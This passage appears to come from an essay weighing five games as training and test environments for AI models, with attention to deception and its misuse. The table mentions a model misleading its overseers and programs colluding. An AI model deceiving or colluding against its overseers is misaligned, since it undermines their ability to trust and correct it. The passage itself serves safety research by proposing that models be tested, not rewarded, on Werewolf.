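| Chess | Searching ahead when nothing is hidden | Cheats at chess; military planners, after much adaptation | Little, apart from catching cheats |
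| Poker | Bluffing at the right rate and staying unpredictable | Cheats at online poker; armed forces, if one counts that as misuse | Possible methods for cybersecurity and fraud prevention |
| Diplomacy | Winning allies and judging when to break a promise | Fraudsters, influence campaigns and dishonest negotiators | Ways to recognize false promises, if researchers record what players planned |
| Werewolf | Hiding a role in conversation, or exposing someone who does | Fraudsters; a model that wants to mislead its overseers | Many lies to learn from, with a record of every player's role |
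| Hanabi | Giving hints that a partner will understand | Programs that collude; manipulators who can predict what people will believe | Better teamwork with people, but little help in catching lies |

A lab that cared only about avoiding misuse would choose chess, but it would learn nothing about whether its models deceive people. Werewolf is close to the other extreme, since models that play it practise a skill that fraudsters need. But it may also be the most useful of the five games to defenders, because researchers can compare what players claim with what happened.

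Diplomacy is harder to justify. It rewards some of the same skills, but its ordinary records contain only messages and moves, so researchers can't easily tell a lie from a change of plan. It may also be a riskier training environment than Werewolf, since no assigned role marks the model's lies as part of the game. Poker carries less risk of this kind because a model bluffs by betting, not by persuading anyone in conversation.

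A lab worried about dishonesty therefore has reason to train models on Hanabi or poker rather than on either game of negotiation and lies, but to test them on Werewolf. It could have every new model play Werewolf before release without ever rewarding a model for winning as a werewolf.
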